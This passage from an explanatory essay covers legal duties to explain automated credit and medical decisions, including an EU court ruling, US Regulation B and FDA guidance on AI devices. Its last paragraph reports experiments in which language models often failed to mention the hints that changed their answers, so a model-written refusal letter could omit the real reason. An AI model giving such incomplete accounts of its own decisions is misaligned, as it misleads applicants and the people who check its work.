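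The court did not think a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would meet this duty, because she wouldn't be able to understand either. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different personal data would have changed the result. If the credit company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must show that information to the regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. The ruling is about reasons and doesn't give her a right to accuracy figures.

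A bank can give this kind of explanation even for an opaque model. It can lower the woman's recorded debts from €14,000 to €8,000, run the model again, and tell her if the answer changes to yes. That statement is short and exactly true of the two versions of her data that the bank tested. Feature scores are much less suitable because they can be a poor guide to what happens when an input changes.

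### What US law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main rule, Regulation B, entitle refused applicants to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Under the regulation, a lender can't satisfy this duty by telling an applicant that she failed to reach the required score, so the 92% would not be enough on its own. Official comments on the rule require the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually considered, and forbid lenders to leave out a principal reason. But the duty covers only reasons, and the lender doesn't have to describe how a factor counted. "Length of residence" is acceptable, even if the applicant can't tell whether she moved too recently or why it matters.

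US guidance on medical devices puts performance first. In draft guidance from January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that makers of AI devices report how well the devices perform, including for different groups of patients, and describe the devices' limitations and how they will be monitored. The agency also warns that explanation tools can mislead users unless developers test them with the people who will use them. Its final guidance on planned changes, from December 2024, lets a maker describe future updates and how it will test them, so that it doesn't need a new authorisation for each one. These documents are recommendations, but companies have good reason to follow them.

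Reasons matter more for some software that advises clinicians. A 2016 law exempts such software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The law thus substitutes access to reasons for the FDA's check on performance, the reverse of what Ghassemi and colleagues propose. This is sensible if doctors can check the guideline the software cites, but risky if they get only a persuasive paragraph.

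### True but incomplete reasons

These duties all require the reasons to be true, but none requires complete faithfulness. Regulation B requires the principal reasons, Article 86 requires the main elements, and the Court of Justice requires an explanation short enough to understand. A made-up reason would violate Regulation B even if the refusal was correct and the reason sounded sensible.

More than one set of reasons for refusing credit can count as true. The comments on Regulation B let lenders choose reasons by comparing an applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose a refused applicant has 20 points for income and 12 for payment history. People who only just passed average 30 and 18, so she is furthest behind them on income. All applicants average 31 and 30, so she is furthest behind them on payment history. The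 lender could lawfully give either as her main reason, although she would need to do different things to improve each score.

These methods suit a traditional scorecard, which gives each factor its own points. A neural network has no such points, so the bank needs another way to divide the result among the factors, and different attribution methods may produce different reasons.

If a bank used a language model to decide and then asked it to write the refusal letter, the risk of a misleading letter would be greater. In the hint experiments, models often failed to mention what had changed their answers, so the letter could leave out the real reason. The bank could change each factor stated in the letter and run the application again to see whether the estimated risk changes. This would help catch a stated reason that played no part in the decision, but not a real reason that the letter left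 out.
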